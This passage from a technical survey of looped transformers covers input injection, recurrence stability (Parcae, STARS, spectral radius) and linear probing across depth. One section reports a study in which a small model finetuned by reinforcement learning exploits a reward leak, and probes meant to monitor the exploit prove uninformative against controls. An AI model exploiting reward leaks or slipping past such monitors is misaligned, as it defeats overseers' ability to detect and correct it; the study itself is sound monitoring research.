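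For one channel, the update becomes

h_(t+1) = a·h_t + b·m·s + r_t

Here s is +1 or −1, m is the size of the feature in the input, b is the strength of injection, and r_t is whatever the core adds, with |r_t| no larger than r. Suppose the channel starts at zero and the carry a is at least 0 and below 1. Unrolling the loop gives

h_t = (b·m·s + r_(t−1)) + a·(b·m·s + r_(t−2)) + … + a^(t−1)·(b·m·s + r_0)

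If s = +1, every bracket is at least b·m − r, and none of the factors in front of the brackets is negative. Therefore

h_t ≥ (b·m − r)·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a)

If b·m is greater than r, this is positive for every t ≥ 1. The same argument with the signs reversed covers s = −1. The channel therefore keeps the feature's sign at every depth, whatever the core adds within its limit. For example, with s = +1, b = m = 1, a carry of 0.5 and disturbances of up to 0.6, the channel's value after eight iterations is between 0.80 and 3.19.

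The carry accumulates injections and disturbances at the same rate, so it does not appear in the condition. Without injection, the feature shrinks while the disturbances accumulate. Even if the core adds no more than 0.1 per iteration, a feature of size 1 is guaranteed to stay readable for only two iterations at a carry of 0.5 and six at a carry of 0.9.

This calculation illustrates how injection can outweigh interference, but it doesn't establish that this happens in any trained model. The condition is hard to meet. In Buehlmaier's networks with random weights, the block's output had a typical size of about 1 per entry. Huang and colleagues trained diagonal-carry models that initially injected about 80 percent of a normalised input, whose entries also have a typical size of about 1. If their cores behaved like Buehlmaier's, the disturbance in a typical channel could exceed the injection,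 and the guarantee would not apply. A feature might still meet the condition, because a probe reads a direction across thousands of channels and a feature can be much larger along its own direction than in any single channel, but this has to be measured for each feature and model.

The argument also fails if training produces a core that subtracts the feature each time injection adds it. The state at the end of each iteration would then not contain the feature, although a probe placed just after the injection would still find it. The worst case assumes that every disturbance pushes in the wrong direction. Random disturbances would partly cancel, so a feature can survive even where the guarantee fails.

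Normalisation inside the loop is another problem. LayerNorm can change the signs of entries because it subtracts their average, whereas only dividing a vector by its size preserves them. For example, LayerNorm turns (1, 4, 4) into a multiple of (−2, 1, 1), so the first entry changes sign. Normalisation also makes the carry, the share of the old state that survives, depend on the size of the whole vector. The carry is then no longer constant, so the unrolled sum no longer holds. This affects Huginn, which normalises its residual stream in the loop.

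A random starting state adds a^t·h_0 to the channel. At a carry of 0.5, only 1/256 of it remains after eight iterations, so it can cause probe errors in early iterations but hardly any later. At a carry of 0.9, 43 percent of it remains after eight iterations, but the injected signal is by then 5.7 times a single injection. Negative carries cause a more lasting problem because successive injections partly cancel. At a carry of −0.5, the disturbance must stay below a third of the injection to guarantee that the channel keeps the injection's sign at every depth.

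An input feature can remain linearly readable even if the loop's state never settles. Buehlmaier tested random initialisations with carries below 1 and found that one or two in ten did not settle within 20,000 iterations, although their states stayed bounded. In wider networks with a carry of 0.9, the share rose to 29 percent. A model that Buehlmaier trained on the copying task gave the correct symbol only within a few iterations of its training depth and lost it once the state settled, so an input feature can remain readable after the loop has lost the answer it computed from that feature.

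### Why a stable loop without injection forgets the prompt

For a nonlinear core, the simplest argument uses contractions. A map is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor L < 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying such a map leads every starting point to the same fixed point. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) treats this as the goal for a small looped transformer with the update h_(t+1) = f(h_t), because it guarantees stable computation.

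If the prompt enters only as the starting state, however, the same guarantee implies that the loop erases it. For two prompts with starting states h_0 and h_0′, the distance between the states after t iterations is at most L^t times the initial distance. In the limit both prompts produce the same state, so no probe, linear or otherwise, can distinguish them.

With injection, the core receives the input at every iteration. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) analyses a core that receives the weighted sum α·h_t + β·x, where h_t is the current state and x is the input. If two runs have the same input but different starting states, the β·x terms cancel when we subtract one run from the other. Each iteration therefore multiplies the distance between the states by at most α·λ, where λ is the most by which the core can stretch a difference. If α·λ is below 1, the loop has exactly one fixed point for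 each input. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion assuming only that the map is a contraction within a limited region.

In both kinds of loop, contraction removes all trace of the starting state. The prompt is lost too if the starting state holds its only copy, but not if injection supplies another. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses Huginn's random start and injection for this reason, and warns that without injection the core can drift away from the input over many iterations.

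The theorem guarantees one fixed point per input, but different inputs can share the same one. For example, a core that did not use β·x would satisfy the theorem, yet every prompt would converge to the same fixed point.

A loop without injection can also fail without being a contraction. Yang and colleagues trained a regression model without injection, and it diverged when they ran it past its training depth, whereas a contraction would have converged. Explaining such failures takes a more general argument.

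### Labovich's theorem about loops without recall

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, drops the assumption of a contraction. The paper calls input injection "recall" and a loop without it "autonomous". It argues that a looped model is safe to run for any number of iterations only if it does well on three "axes of stability":

- Local attractivity means that a state near a fixed point moves towards it under further iterations.
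- Input-dependence means that the fixed point varies meaningfully with the input.
- Geometry concerns how broad the range of parameter settings is that gives both of these. If the range is narrow, training can easily miss it.

The argument against autonomous loops starts from the function g(h) = f(h) − h, which is zero exactly at the fixed points of f. Labovich assumes that at each fixed point, small changes to the state and the parameters together can move g in every direction. A theorem from differential topology then implies that for almost all parameter settings, changes to the state alone are enough. This means the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to h is invertible at every fixed point.

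If the derivative of g is invertible at every fixed point, each fixed point is isolated, because any small step away from it makes g nonzero. A set of isolated points in a finite-dimensional space is countable, so the fixed points can be put in a numbered list. If normalisation also confines the state to a bounded region, the list is finite.

The phrase "almost all" excludes maps such as the identity, f(h) = h. Every state is a fixed point of the identity, so it stores any input perfectly. Even a tiny change to the map usually destroys this property. For example, f(h) = 0.99h + 0.1 has a single fixed point at 10, and every starting value converges to it.

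An autonomous loop that converges can therefore only reach an end state on this list, and the region, or basin, that contains the starting state determines which one. Small changes to the input that leave the starting state in the same basin do not change the end state.

Countability alone doesn't prevent an autonomous loop from preserving a feature such as the requested language. For example, the one-channel loop f(h) = tanh(2h) has attracting fixed points at about −0.96 and +0.96. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.9 both lead to +0.96, so the loop loses the size of the input but keeps its sign forever without any injection. A thousand such channels together have 2^1000 attracting fixed points, enough to store a thousand yes-or-no features, each of which a linear probe could read.

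Labovich also argues that autonomous loops are hard to train. If the loop approaches an attracting fixed point, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations. Near +0.96 in the example above, each iteration reduces the effect of a small change to about a sixth. Training depends on these derivatives, so it gets almost no signal about how to assign inputs to the right basins. If the fixed point repels nearby states, the loop practically never reaches it. In the borderline case between attracting and repelling, convergence is slow and the derivatives with respect to the parameters may explode.

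The theorem describes the limit of many iterations, so it matters less for short loops. A carry of 0.999 per iteration would eventually erase a stored feature, but 99 percent of the feature remains after eight iterations. Huang and colleagues note that Huginn's states approach fixed points and Ouro's do not, so a result about fixed points has little direct bearing on what Ouro retains over its four iterations.

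### How recall changes the fixed point

With recall, the update is h_(t+1) = f(h_t, e). Suppose the state converges to a fixed point h* at which the spectral radius of ∂f/∂h, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the state, is below 1. Labovich proves that the effect of a small change in the input then converges to

dh*/de = (I − ∂f/∂h)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂e

This is the nonlinear counterpart of the linear loop, where ∂f/∂h is A, ∂f/∂e is B, and the formula gives (I − A)⁻¹B, the limit of G_t as t grows. The result need not be zero, so the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input instead of jumping between predetermined points. Small changes to the starting state have no lasting effect.

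The formula also extends the earlier conclusion about which features survive. For small changes around one prompt, the fixed point reflects exactly the input directions that ∂f/∂e lets through. But in a nonlinear core the derivatives vary from prompt to prompt, so the direction that encodes a feature in the state may vary too. A linear probe needs one direction that works for all prompts, and Labovich's theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

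Convergence also depends on where the input enters. Labovich distinguishes external recall, in which the core's first layer receives a mixture of state and input, from internal recall, in which the old state stays on the residual path and the input affects only what the layers add. In a one-channel version, let g be the effect of the old state on the mixture and k the derivative of the layer. Each iteration multiplies a small disturbance by (1 + k)·g with external recall and by 1 + k·g with internal recall. If the layer does nothing (k = 0), external recall is stable for any g between −1 and 1. Internal recall then multiplies the disturbance by 1, so the loop is stable only if the layer counteracts the disturbance.

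Outer normalisation, which rescales the state at the end of each iteration, adds another factor to this product and can make it smaller. Labovich tested this on sudoku models, using five puzzles for each of 16 configurations. With internal recall, the state never converged in 20 cases without outer normalisation, but converged in 10 of 20 with it. With external recall, outer normalisation made little difference: the state converged in 16 of 20 cases without it and 14 of 20 with it.

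The spectral radius was below 1 in every case that converged, which is nearly inevitable because iteration rarely settles at a point that repels nearby states. The more informative test recomputed the spectral radius at the same converged states without the outer normalisation. In one single-layer model, it rose from 0.96 to 5.59. The claim that recall with outer normalisation reliably produces stable, input-dependent fixed points rests on measurements like these, because the theorem assumes that the loop has converged to an attracting point.

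### Experiments on chess, sudoku and parity

Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on chess puzzles, sudoku and prefix sums, using at most 30 iterations in training and up to 500 in testing. The chess models trained on puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1600 and were tested on puzzles rated 1600 to 2000. The sudoku models trained on easier grids and were tested on those that required the most backtracking from a conventional solver. In the prefix-sum task, the model had to predict, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. It trained on 32-bit strings and was tested on 512-bit strings.

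The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that the best configuration of each type solved completely, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | No recall | Recall, no outer normalisation | Recall and outer normalisation | 15 distinct layers, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 17.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Sudoku | 8.5 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Prefix sums | 0.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 | not compared |

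Recall made a large difference in all three tasks. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain this, because recall added only 0.13 million to a model of about 1 million, and the unlooped networks, with at least 11.9 million, did no better overall. However, some configurations with recall solved no hard problems, particularly at high learning rates, and Labovich describes the three axes as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

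These scores measure whether the model solves the puzzle, and a model can fail for reasons other than losing its input. The prefix-sum results on short strings show that an autonomous loop can retain a lot of information about its input. The best configuration without recall got every output bit right on 95 percent of new 32-bit strings. Each of the roughly four billion possible strings has a different correct answer, so this model's state must have depended on its input in detail.

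Labovich attributes the collapse on longer strings to the larger state. Fixed points that the network learned for 32 positions do not carry over to 512, whereas chess boards and sudoku grids are the same size in training and testing. A simpler explanation may be that attention in these models covered only five positions, so information from the first bit needs more than a hundred iterations to reach the last position of a 512-bit string. An autonomous loop would have to preserve its unread bits for several times longer than any run in training, while a loop with recall receives them again at every iteration.

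## Keeping the recurrence stable: limits on the spectral norm

A loop that receives its input at every iteration keeps adding to its state, so the state stays bounded only if enough of the old content decays at each step. The one-channel loop h_(t+1) = a·h_t + 1 levels off for any carry a between 0 and 1. Starting from zero, the state reaches 32 after 32 iterations with a carry of 1 and keeps growing. With a carry of 1.2, it reaches about 1,700 in the same number of iterations.

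Large states can produce large gradients, which make the loss jump or training diverge. They also weaken the core's effect on the state. In the usual pre-norm arrangement, each layer normalises its input and adds its output to an unnormalised residual stream. Each layer's output stays roughly the same size as the stream grows, so each iteration changes the state proportionally less.

Post-norm avoids this by normalising the stream itself after each addition. Huginn's developers found looped training unstable at scale and combined pre-norm with post-norm. Prairie and colleagues designed Parcae to limit the carry instead of normalising the stream.

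### How Parcae limits the carry

The design starts from the update h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e), where A carries the state forward, B injects the input e, and R is the nonlinear remainder. Without R, the state converges for every input if all eigenvalues of A have absolute values below 1, and it can grow without bound if any has an absolute value above 1. Plain addition puts the eigenvalues at exactly 1, while concatenation lets training move them anywhere.

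Parcae's solution comes from state-space models, a family of sequence models that treat memory as decay over continuous time. For a single channel, let w be the entry of W e that the channel receives, where W is the learned injection matrix. The continuous equation is

dh/dt = −α·h + w, with α = exp(ℓ)

The learned number ℓ can take any value, but exp(ℓ) is always positive, so the coefficient −α is always negative. The coefficients of all channels together form a negative diagonal matrix. Each iteration of the loop moves the equation forward by a learned step δ, which gives

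h_(t+1) = exp(−δα)·h_t + δ·w

plus whatever the core adds. Because δ and α are positive, the carry exp(−δα) lies between 0 and 1 whatever value training gives ℓ. At δ = 0.8, for example, ℓ = 0 gives a carry of 0.45, ℓ = −2 gives 0.90 and ℓ = 2 gives 0.003. Training can give a channel a long memory or a short one, but it cannot make the carry amplify the state.

The factor exp(−δα) solves the decay part of the equation exactly, while δ·w is an approximation that ignores decay during the step. The loop therefore settles somewhat higher than the continuous equation would, at 1.45w instead of w when δ = 0.8 and α = 1.

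### Evidence from training runs

Unstable designs tend to fail first at high learning rates, where each training step changes the weights more. Prairie and colleagues trained three designs at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. A pre-norm looped model with an unconstrained carry converged only at the lowest rate. A version that normalised the residual stream also converged at 0.0004. The third design, Parcae, converged at all five. The pre-norm runs that diverged had learned a carry matrix with a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the radius stayed below 1 in those that converged.

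This pattern alone does not show that the carry caused the explosions, because some other fault in training could have caused both. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Prairie and colleagues turned a 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped model and its training diverged. When they constrained the carry, the model trained successfully and reached a validation loss of 2.97 at eight iterations.

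With a single iteration, however, that model's loss was 8.99. Drawing a separate number of iterations for each training sequence, rather than one for each small batch, lowered this to 3.38 and left the loss at eight iterations almost unchanged. Also normalising the injected input brought the loss to 3.28 at one iteration and 2.95 at eight.

Buehlmaier reproduced the explosion in a very small model trained on Shakespeare's text. At the two highest learning rates, an unconstrained carry rose to 1.20 and 1.84, and at the highest rate the state grew to more than 2,000 times its size at the lowest rate. A carry with Parcae's constraint never exceeded 0.79. The loss stayed finite throughout because the model normalises its final state before predicting, so the state can explode without any sign of it in the loss curve. Each setting had only one run.

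The constrained design also predicts text better than earlier looped models. At about 100 million parameters, Parcae had a validation perplexity of 13.59, against 14.23 for a looped model that normalised its stream. At about 350 million parameters, the gap was about 6 percent. Prairie and colleagues chose learning rates that suited the older design and did not tune them for Parcae. But the two designs differ in more than the carry, so the constraint may account for only part of the gain.

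### An explosion that the carry did not cause

Prairie and colleagues' first attempt at a 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae trained well for about 150,000 steps, and then its state exploded, even though the carry was within its limits and the spectral norms of A and B had stayed steady. When they ran saved copies of the model for 24 iterations, the state jumped in the first iteration and hardly grew afterwards. The jump came from the injected input, before the core's layers ran, and they traced it to a single prelude layer that had begun to produce enormous outputs.

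A carry below 1 limits how large the accumulated injections can become relative to a single injection, but it doesn't limit the size of the injection itself. Prairie and colleagues therefore normalised the vector e before injecting it, and the next 1.3-billion-parameter run remained stable. Normalising discards the length of e at each position, so the loop would still receive features encoded in e's direction but not those encoded only in its length.

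### Spectral norm and spectral radius

Prairie and colleagues describe their constraint as a limit on the spectral norm, but their stability condition concerns eigenvalues and therefore the spectral radius. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector in one application. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and it determines whether vectors eventually grow or shrink when the matrix is applied repeatedly. The spectral radius never exceeds the spectral norm but can be much smaller.

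Buehlmaier illustrates the gap with a two-channel matrix that keeps 90 percent of each channel and also adds five times the second channel to the first:

(x, y) → (0.9x + 5y, 0.9y)

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every vector eventually shrinks towards zero. But the vector (0, 1) first becomes (5, 0.9), and its first entry is about 19 after eight iterations. That entry is still above 13 after 20 iterations and falls to 0.015 only after 100. In a model that runs only eight iterations, it would grow at every step.

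Matrices like this are common in looped models with concatenation. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently wide model, the usual random initialisation almost certainly gives the carry matrix a spectral radius below 1. With the common Xavier initialisation, the radius approaches 0.82 as the width grows. The spectral norm of the same matrix is about twice that, 1.63, according to random-matrix theory. The carry can therefore stretch some states by up to about 63% in a single iteration, although applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks them all.

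A diagonal carry multiplies each channel by its own factor and never mixes channels, so its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector, equals its largest factor, which is also its largest eigenvalue. Parcae keeps all these factors below 1, so the carry shrinks every state at every iteration.

### What a bounded carry does to features

In the linear loop, a carry below 1 makes the starting state fade and limits the total contribution of the injections. If the core adds nothing and the state has settled, a channel with carry a gets a share of 1 − a of its signal from the latest injection and the rest from earlier ones. At a carry of 0.45, 55 percent of the signal comes from the latest injection, compared with 10 percent at 0.9. A loop with small carries therefore has a short memory and depends mostly on re-supply to keep input features readable.

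Trained models that use concatenation seem to have small carries even without a constraint. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in three pretrained language models that other researchers had converted into looped models with injection. At 0.52, the slowest-fading direction retains about 0.5 percent of its value after eight iterations. Huginn's radius was 0.24, but this is only a rough guide to how much it retains because the model also normalises its stream. These models all trained successfully, so the figures do not contradict Prairie and colleagues' finding that unconstrained carries can exceed 1.

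A small carry shortens only the memory that bypasses the core. The core's layers also receive the old state and can copy parts of it into the new one. Buehlmaier tested this with the task in which a symbol must travel one position per iteration. The input at later positions is only filler, so injection cannot re-supply the symbol there and the state must pass it on. Buehlmaier trained one model with a learned carry and three with carries fixed at 0.5, 0.02 and 0. With six filler positions, all four scored 100 percent. The model with a carry of 0 had no linear memory, so its attention and feed-forward layers must have passed the symbol on.

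When Buehlmaier set the learned carry to zero after training, accuracy fell from 100 to 14 percent, with chance at 7 percent. The other weights had adapted to a carry of about 0.5, and removing it changed the size of every state, so the drop doesn't show that the carry had stored the symbol.

The carry mattered more when Buehlmaier varied the number of iterations during training, as Parcae and Huginn do. Models with a fixed carry of 0 or 0.02 stayed near chance, while those with a carry of 0.5 learned the task, though less reliably than before. Training still barely changed the carry when it was trainable, so Buehlmaier suspects that the carry helps optimisation more than it serves as memory.

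The carry constraint therefore doesn't determine whether a loop preserves its features or re-derives them. With a small carry, a feature may come from the latest injection, or the core may copy or recompute it. A large carry makes a feature easy to store, but the core may still recompute it.

### How the layers change the stability of the loop

Parcae constrains A but not R, and stability depends on both. Once the loop has settled, a small disturbance to its state is multiplied at each iteration by the update's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old. This Jacobian is the sum of A and the derivatives of R. In one channel, a carry of 0.9 from A and a derivative of +0.3 from R multiply the disturbance by 1.2 at every iteration, so it grows. A carry of 1.2 and a derivative of −0.5 multiply it by 0.7, so it decays.

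A carry below 1 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a fixed point to be stable. Buehlmaier shows that in a core that normalises what its layers read, a carry below 1 does guarantee that the state remains bounded and at least one fixed point exists. The loop may never reach a fixed point, though, as with the random initialisations that failed to settle. Conversely, Labovich found that many sudoku models that converged had a spectral radius above 1 in the matrix applied to the old state, while the radius of the whole loop was below 1.

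Normalisation can make the layers less sensitive as the carry grows, an effect that Buehlmaier calls gain control. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so a disturbance of fixed size has a tenth of the effect when the state is ten times larger. The carry sets the size of the settled state, which is f / (1 − a) if every channel has the same carry a and the core's layers add f at each iteration. Normalisation keeps f at roughly the same size, so raising the carry from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the state about five times larger and the layers about five times less sensitive. In Buehlmaier's randomly initialised networks, the layers could amplify a disturbance by at most about 2.5·(1 − a) in one iteration. Adding the carry gives an upper limit of a + 2.5·(1 − a) for the whole update. This limit approaches 1 as the carry rises but never falls below it, so gain control alone cannot guarantee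 that the loop is a contraction.

The table shows Buehlmaier's measurements for one network with 32 channels.

| Carry | Upper limit on one-step amplification | Spectral norm of the Jacobian | Spectral radius of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.93 | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

At every carry, some disturbances grow in the first iteration, but all eventually die out because the spectral radius is below 1. The average radius over several networks rose from 0.84 at a carry of 0.3 to 0.99 at a carry of 0.95, so loops with a higher carry took longer to recover.

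A single channel can have the same effect. With all 32 carries at 0.5, the loop settled after 168 iterations. When Buehlmaier raised one carry to 0.99, making that channel the best able to store a feature, the loop took 1,535 iterations to settle.

### STARS and the spectral radius of the whole update

A training procedure can penalise the Jacobian of the complete update instead of constraining the carry. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, STARS, in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, because Ouro gets worse when run for longer than in training.

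To find out why loops fail in this way, they trained small looped models on four-digit addition. Each model applied a single layer four times, and they tried three kinds of normalisation in four places. The kind of normalisation made little difference. When they left the residual stream unnormalised, the models stayed accurate for a few iterations beyond training, but then the state drifted and accuracy collapsed. When they normalised the stream, the state stayed bounded but settled at points where the model could no longer give the right answer. They call this a trade-off between effectiveness and stability. Neither adding a prelude and a coda nor penalising the distance between successive states removed it.

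Their models had no input injection, so the trade-off may be specific to carry loops, whose fixed points are the same for every prompt. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* addresses a similar dilemma in a loop that receives its input at every iteration. The state of its pre-norm model also grew with depth. Scaling down the residual stream at each layer and again between iterations kept the state bounded, and the model then maintained its performance over longer loops than a post-norm version did.

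STARS varies the number of iterations during training and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = 0.9 × prediction loss + 0.1 × (estimated spectral radius)²

Computing the eigenvalues of such a large Jacobian J is impractical. STARS instead applies J to a random vector, rescales the result to length 1, applies J again and uses the length of the new vector as an estimate of the spectral radius. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) had earlier penalised the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. That norm is only an upper limit on the spectral radius, but penalising it did reduce the radius in their models. Yang, Han and colleagues argue that limiting a norm restricts the model more than stability requires.

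However, the short estimate in STARS can be far from the spectral radius. For Buehlmaier's two-channel matrix, starting from (0, 1), it gives 1.78, although the spectral radius is 0.9. Buehlmaier also proves that when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the Jacobian's eigenvalues depend only on how each position's state affects itself. A penalty on the exact spectral radius would therefore not directly limit how strongly one position influences another. The STARS estimate also depends on those influences, so penalizing it may reduce how much the core moves features between positions.

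On addition, STARS produced a model that stayed at 100 percent accuracy however many iterations it ran, and its state converged quickly to a fixed point. A loop can therefore converge and keep its answer without injection, as long as different answers lead to different fixed points.

The researchers also fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 mathematical problems, with and without STARS. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

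| Iterations | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

STARS had the best result at each depth, and its accuracy fell 8.6 points between four and eight iterations, compared with 17.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty and the varied iteration counts both contribute to this advantage, since each slowed the decline when the researchers tested it separately. Accuracy still fell after four iterations, so the penalty reduced the instability without removing it.

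### What trained loops converge to

A core usually contains several layers, and the state changes as it passes through them even after the loop as a whole has settled. If a core has two layers, F₁ and F₂, and a fixed point h*, then F₂(F₁(h*)) = h*. The vector between the two layers, F₁(h*), also returns to itself after one full round, but it need not equal h*. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers. A settled loop repeats a cycle of states, with one fixed point for each layer.

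They looked for these cycles in Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, a converted Llama model and a Parcae model with 770 million parameters, using 256 math word problems. For each layer, they measured how far its state at each iteration was from its state at iteration 128. Huginn, Llama and Parcae approached that final state quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

Attention settles as the state does. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a layer's attention pattern between consecutive iterations is at most a constant times the change in its input vectors. Over eight iterations, each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention in other iterations. This was also true of Ouro, although its patterns did not stay constant in much longer runs. In the converted Llama model, each layer's degree of mixing, which measures how widely it spreads its attention over earlier positions, also became constant.

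One experiment compared randomly initialised 12-layer models to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Without input injection, every arrangement of normalisation was unstable. With injection, most arrangements reached fixed points, but Ouro's did not. The pre-norm model without injection appeared to converge when judged only by the direction of its state, but the state had grown so large that the layers' additions could barely change its direction. A measure based only on direction can therefore make an exploding loop look settled.

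A settled state does not mean that the core has stopped working. With a diagonal carry, a channel at a fixed point satisfies

h* = a·h* + b·e + r

Here b·e is the channel's injected input and r is what the core adds. If the channel holds a feature that the injected input does not contain, such as "Italy" in the riddle about the boot, then b·e is zero and r = (1 − a)·h*. At a carry of 0.5, the core has to add back half of the feature's value at every iteration to keep it from fading. It may copy "Italy" from the old state or solve the riddle again. Attention that has stopped changing is compatible with both, because a layer that solves the riddle again from the same vectors also attends to the same positions.

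## What linear probes at every depth can and cannot show

A linear probe can succeed after every iteration because of injection alone, as the linear loop showed, so researchers can conclude little from its score until they compare it with scores from representations the loop has not processed. Fatima made such comparisons in a small looped model and found that probes inside the loop scored no higher.

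### A reward leak that was readable everywhere

Fatima wanted to know whether probes along the depth of a loop could replace inspecting written reasoning. She finetuned a 2.3-million-parameter recurrent-depth transformer using Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. The prompt contained a reward leak, which is information the model could exploit to earn the reward. She then trained linear probes at every depth of the loop.

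She measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. If a probe gives three positive prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative prompts scores of 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A probe that scores every positive 0.51 and every negative 0.49 has an AUROC of 1, the same as one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01.

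The probes reached 1.0 at every depth, but so did the control probes, which Fatima had registered in advance. The probes' score therefore doesn't establish that they work as a monitor that tracks the exploit through the model's hidden reasoning.

One set of controls probed the base model, before reinforcement learning. Those probes succeeded too, so the probes in the finetuned model need not have detected anything the reward had taught, such as a tendency to use the leak. The base model might still have computed the property inside its loop. Probes on the input embedding alone test whether the loop is needed, because the embedding exists before the first iteration. If the property is perfectly readable there, no iteration is needed to make it readable.

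Fatima also replaced the vectors with a single bit that recorded whether the input contained the leak, and this bit reached an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC of a single bit is the average of its accuracy on positive prompts and its accuracy on negative prompts, so the label that the probes had to predict was almost the same as the presence of the leak. A probe could score nearly as well as Fatima's by detecting only the leak.

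Fatima concludes that, for an exploit that arrives through the input in this architecture, the loop adds no monitoring information beyond what is already in the input. She also concludes that every depth-probing study on a recurrent architecture should include an input-layer baseline. The first conclusion does not extend to all exploits, and she identifies three classes for which she would expect probes to locate the exploit at particular depths. The behaviour of injected features suggests that any such exploit must depend on something a linear probe can't read from the input. For example, the model might attempt an exploit only when its own intermediate answer looks wrong.

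### Why the result does not mean that the loop is idle

Readability at every depth is expected in a re-read loop, because every iteration receives the leak again, but it is not guaranteed. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026), a preliminary study of one looped model, found signs that looping may reduce the fidelity of the model's internal representations.

When a probe on the embedding already has an AUROC of 1.0, probes on the loop's states can only match it or do worse. The core could double the strength of the leak feature, move it to another direction, or erase it and compute it again, and the AUROC would still be 1.0. The scores therefore can't show whether the core re-derives the feature. They also don't measure anything else in the state, so a core that solved a difficult problem in channels unrelated to the leak would leave the scores unchanged.

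A readable feature may also have no effect on the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in ordinary language models. They approximated the feed-forward layers with sparse features, which are easier to trace, and identified which ones contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's top prediction. Removing the features that contributed only to the prediction changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the score changed a quarter of the predictions. A leak probe could likewise score 1.0 in a model whose output does not depend on the leak.

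### Controls for a depth-probing study

Fatima's controls cover the input and the effect of finetuning. A fuller protocol adds three comparisons, because a property absent from the input embedding may still become readable for uninteresting reasons.

| Compare the probe on the loop state with | What a difference indicates | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the token embeddings, and one on the injected vector e | Later layers made the property easier to read | Whether training taught them to |
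| A probe on an untrained loop of the same design | Training contributed | Which stage of training, and which part of the model |
| A probe on the same model before finetuning | Finetuning changed what the state makes readable | Whether the model uses it |
| A probe trained on shuffled or random labels | The state supplied the answer, not the probe's capacity to memorise | How the state came to contain it |
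| The same probe, trained at one depth and reused at the others | The feature changed direction or strength between depths | Whether the core or the carry changed it |

### Choosing the input baseline

A baseline probe at a single position can make the loop look more capable than it is. In the earlier example of a prompt that asks for a German reply, the final question mark's embedding contains no information about the reply language, so a probe on the loop state there may beat the baseline only because attention moved the information. A second baseline that covers the whole prompt, such as a probe on the average of its token embeddings, can test for this. If it succeeds, moving the feature was enough and no layer had to compute it. In a model with a prelude, a probe on e at the question mark shows whether the prelude had already moved the feature there.

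Subtracting the baseline's score from the loop state's score causes another problem. The state might lose part of what the embedding contained and gain something new, and the two changes would cancel. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the embedding to both probes. Applied to a loop, their measure is

Perf([e; h_t]) − Perf([e; 0])

where Perf is a probe's performance and the zeros take the place of the missing state. The state now gets credit only for what it adds to e, and loses nothing for what it has dropped.

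The choice between the two measures can reverse a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues probed the 12 layers of the language model RoBERTa for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Simple subtraction suggested that this information faded in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that only the part available from the word itself faded, while the part that depended on context persisted into deeper layers. In a loop with injection, the contextual part might fade while the word's part persists, because injection keeps resupplying only the word's part.

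Neither measure helps much when the baseline's accuracy is already at its ceiling. If e alone predicts the label perfectly, as in the reward-leak study, the conditional score is zero whatever the loop does. To learn about the loop, researchers have to choose a property that the baseline cannot already predict.

### Exclusive-or and the untrained loop

The exclusive-or of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is such a property. It is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. No linear probe can extract it from a vector that encodes the two bits separately. For example, suppose an exploit works only when exactly one of two flags in the prompt is set. A linear probe can read each flag from the embedding, but not whether exactly one is set.

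A linear probe cannot recover the exclusive-or from e, and injection with a linear carry cannot change that. After any number of iterations, each entry of the resulting state is still a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and so is the output of any linear probe on it. If a linear probe does recover the exclusive-or from the loop state, some nonlinear step must have contributed.

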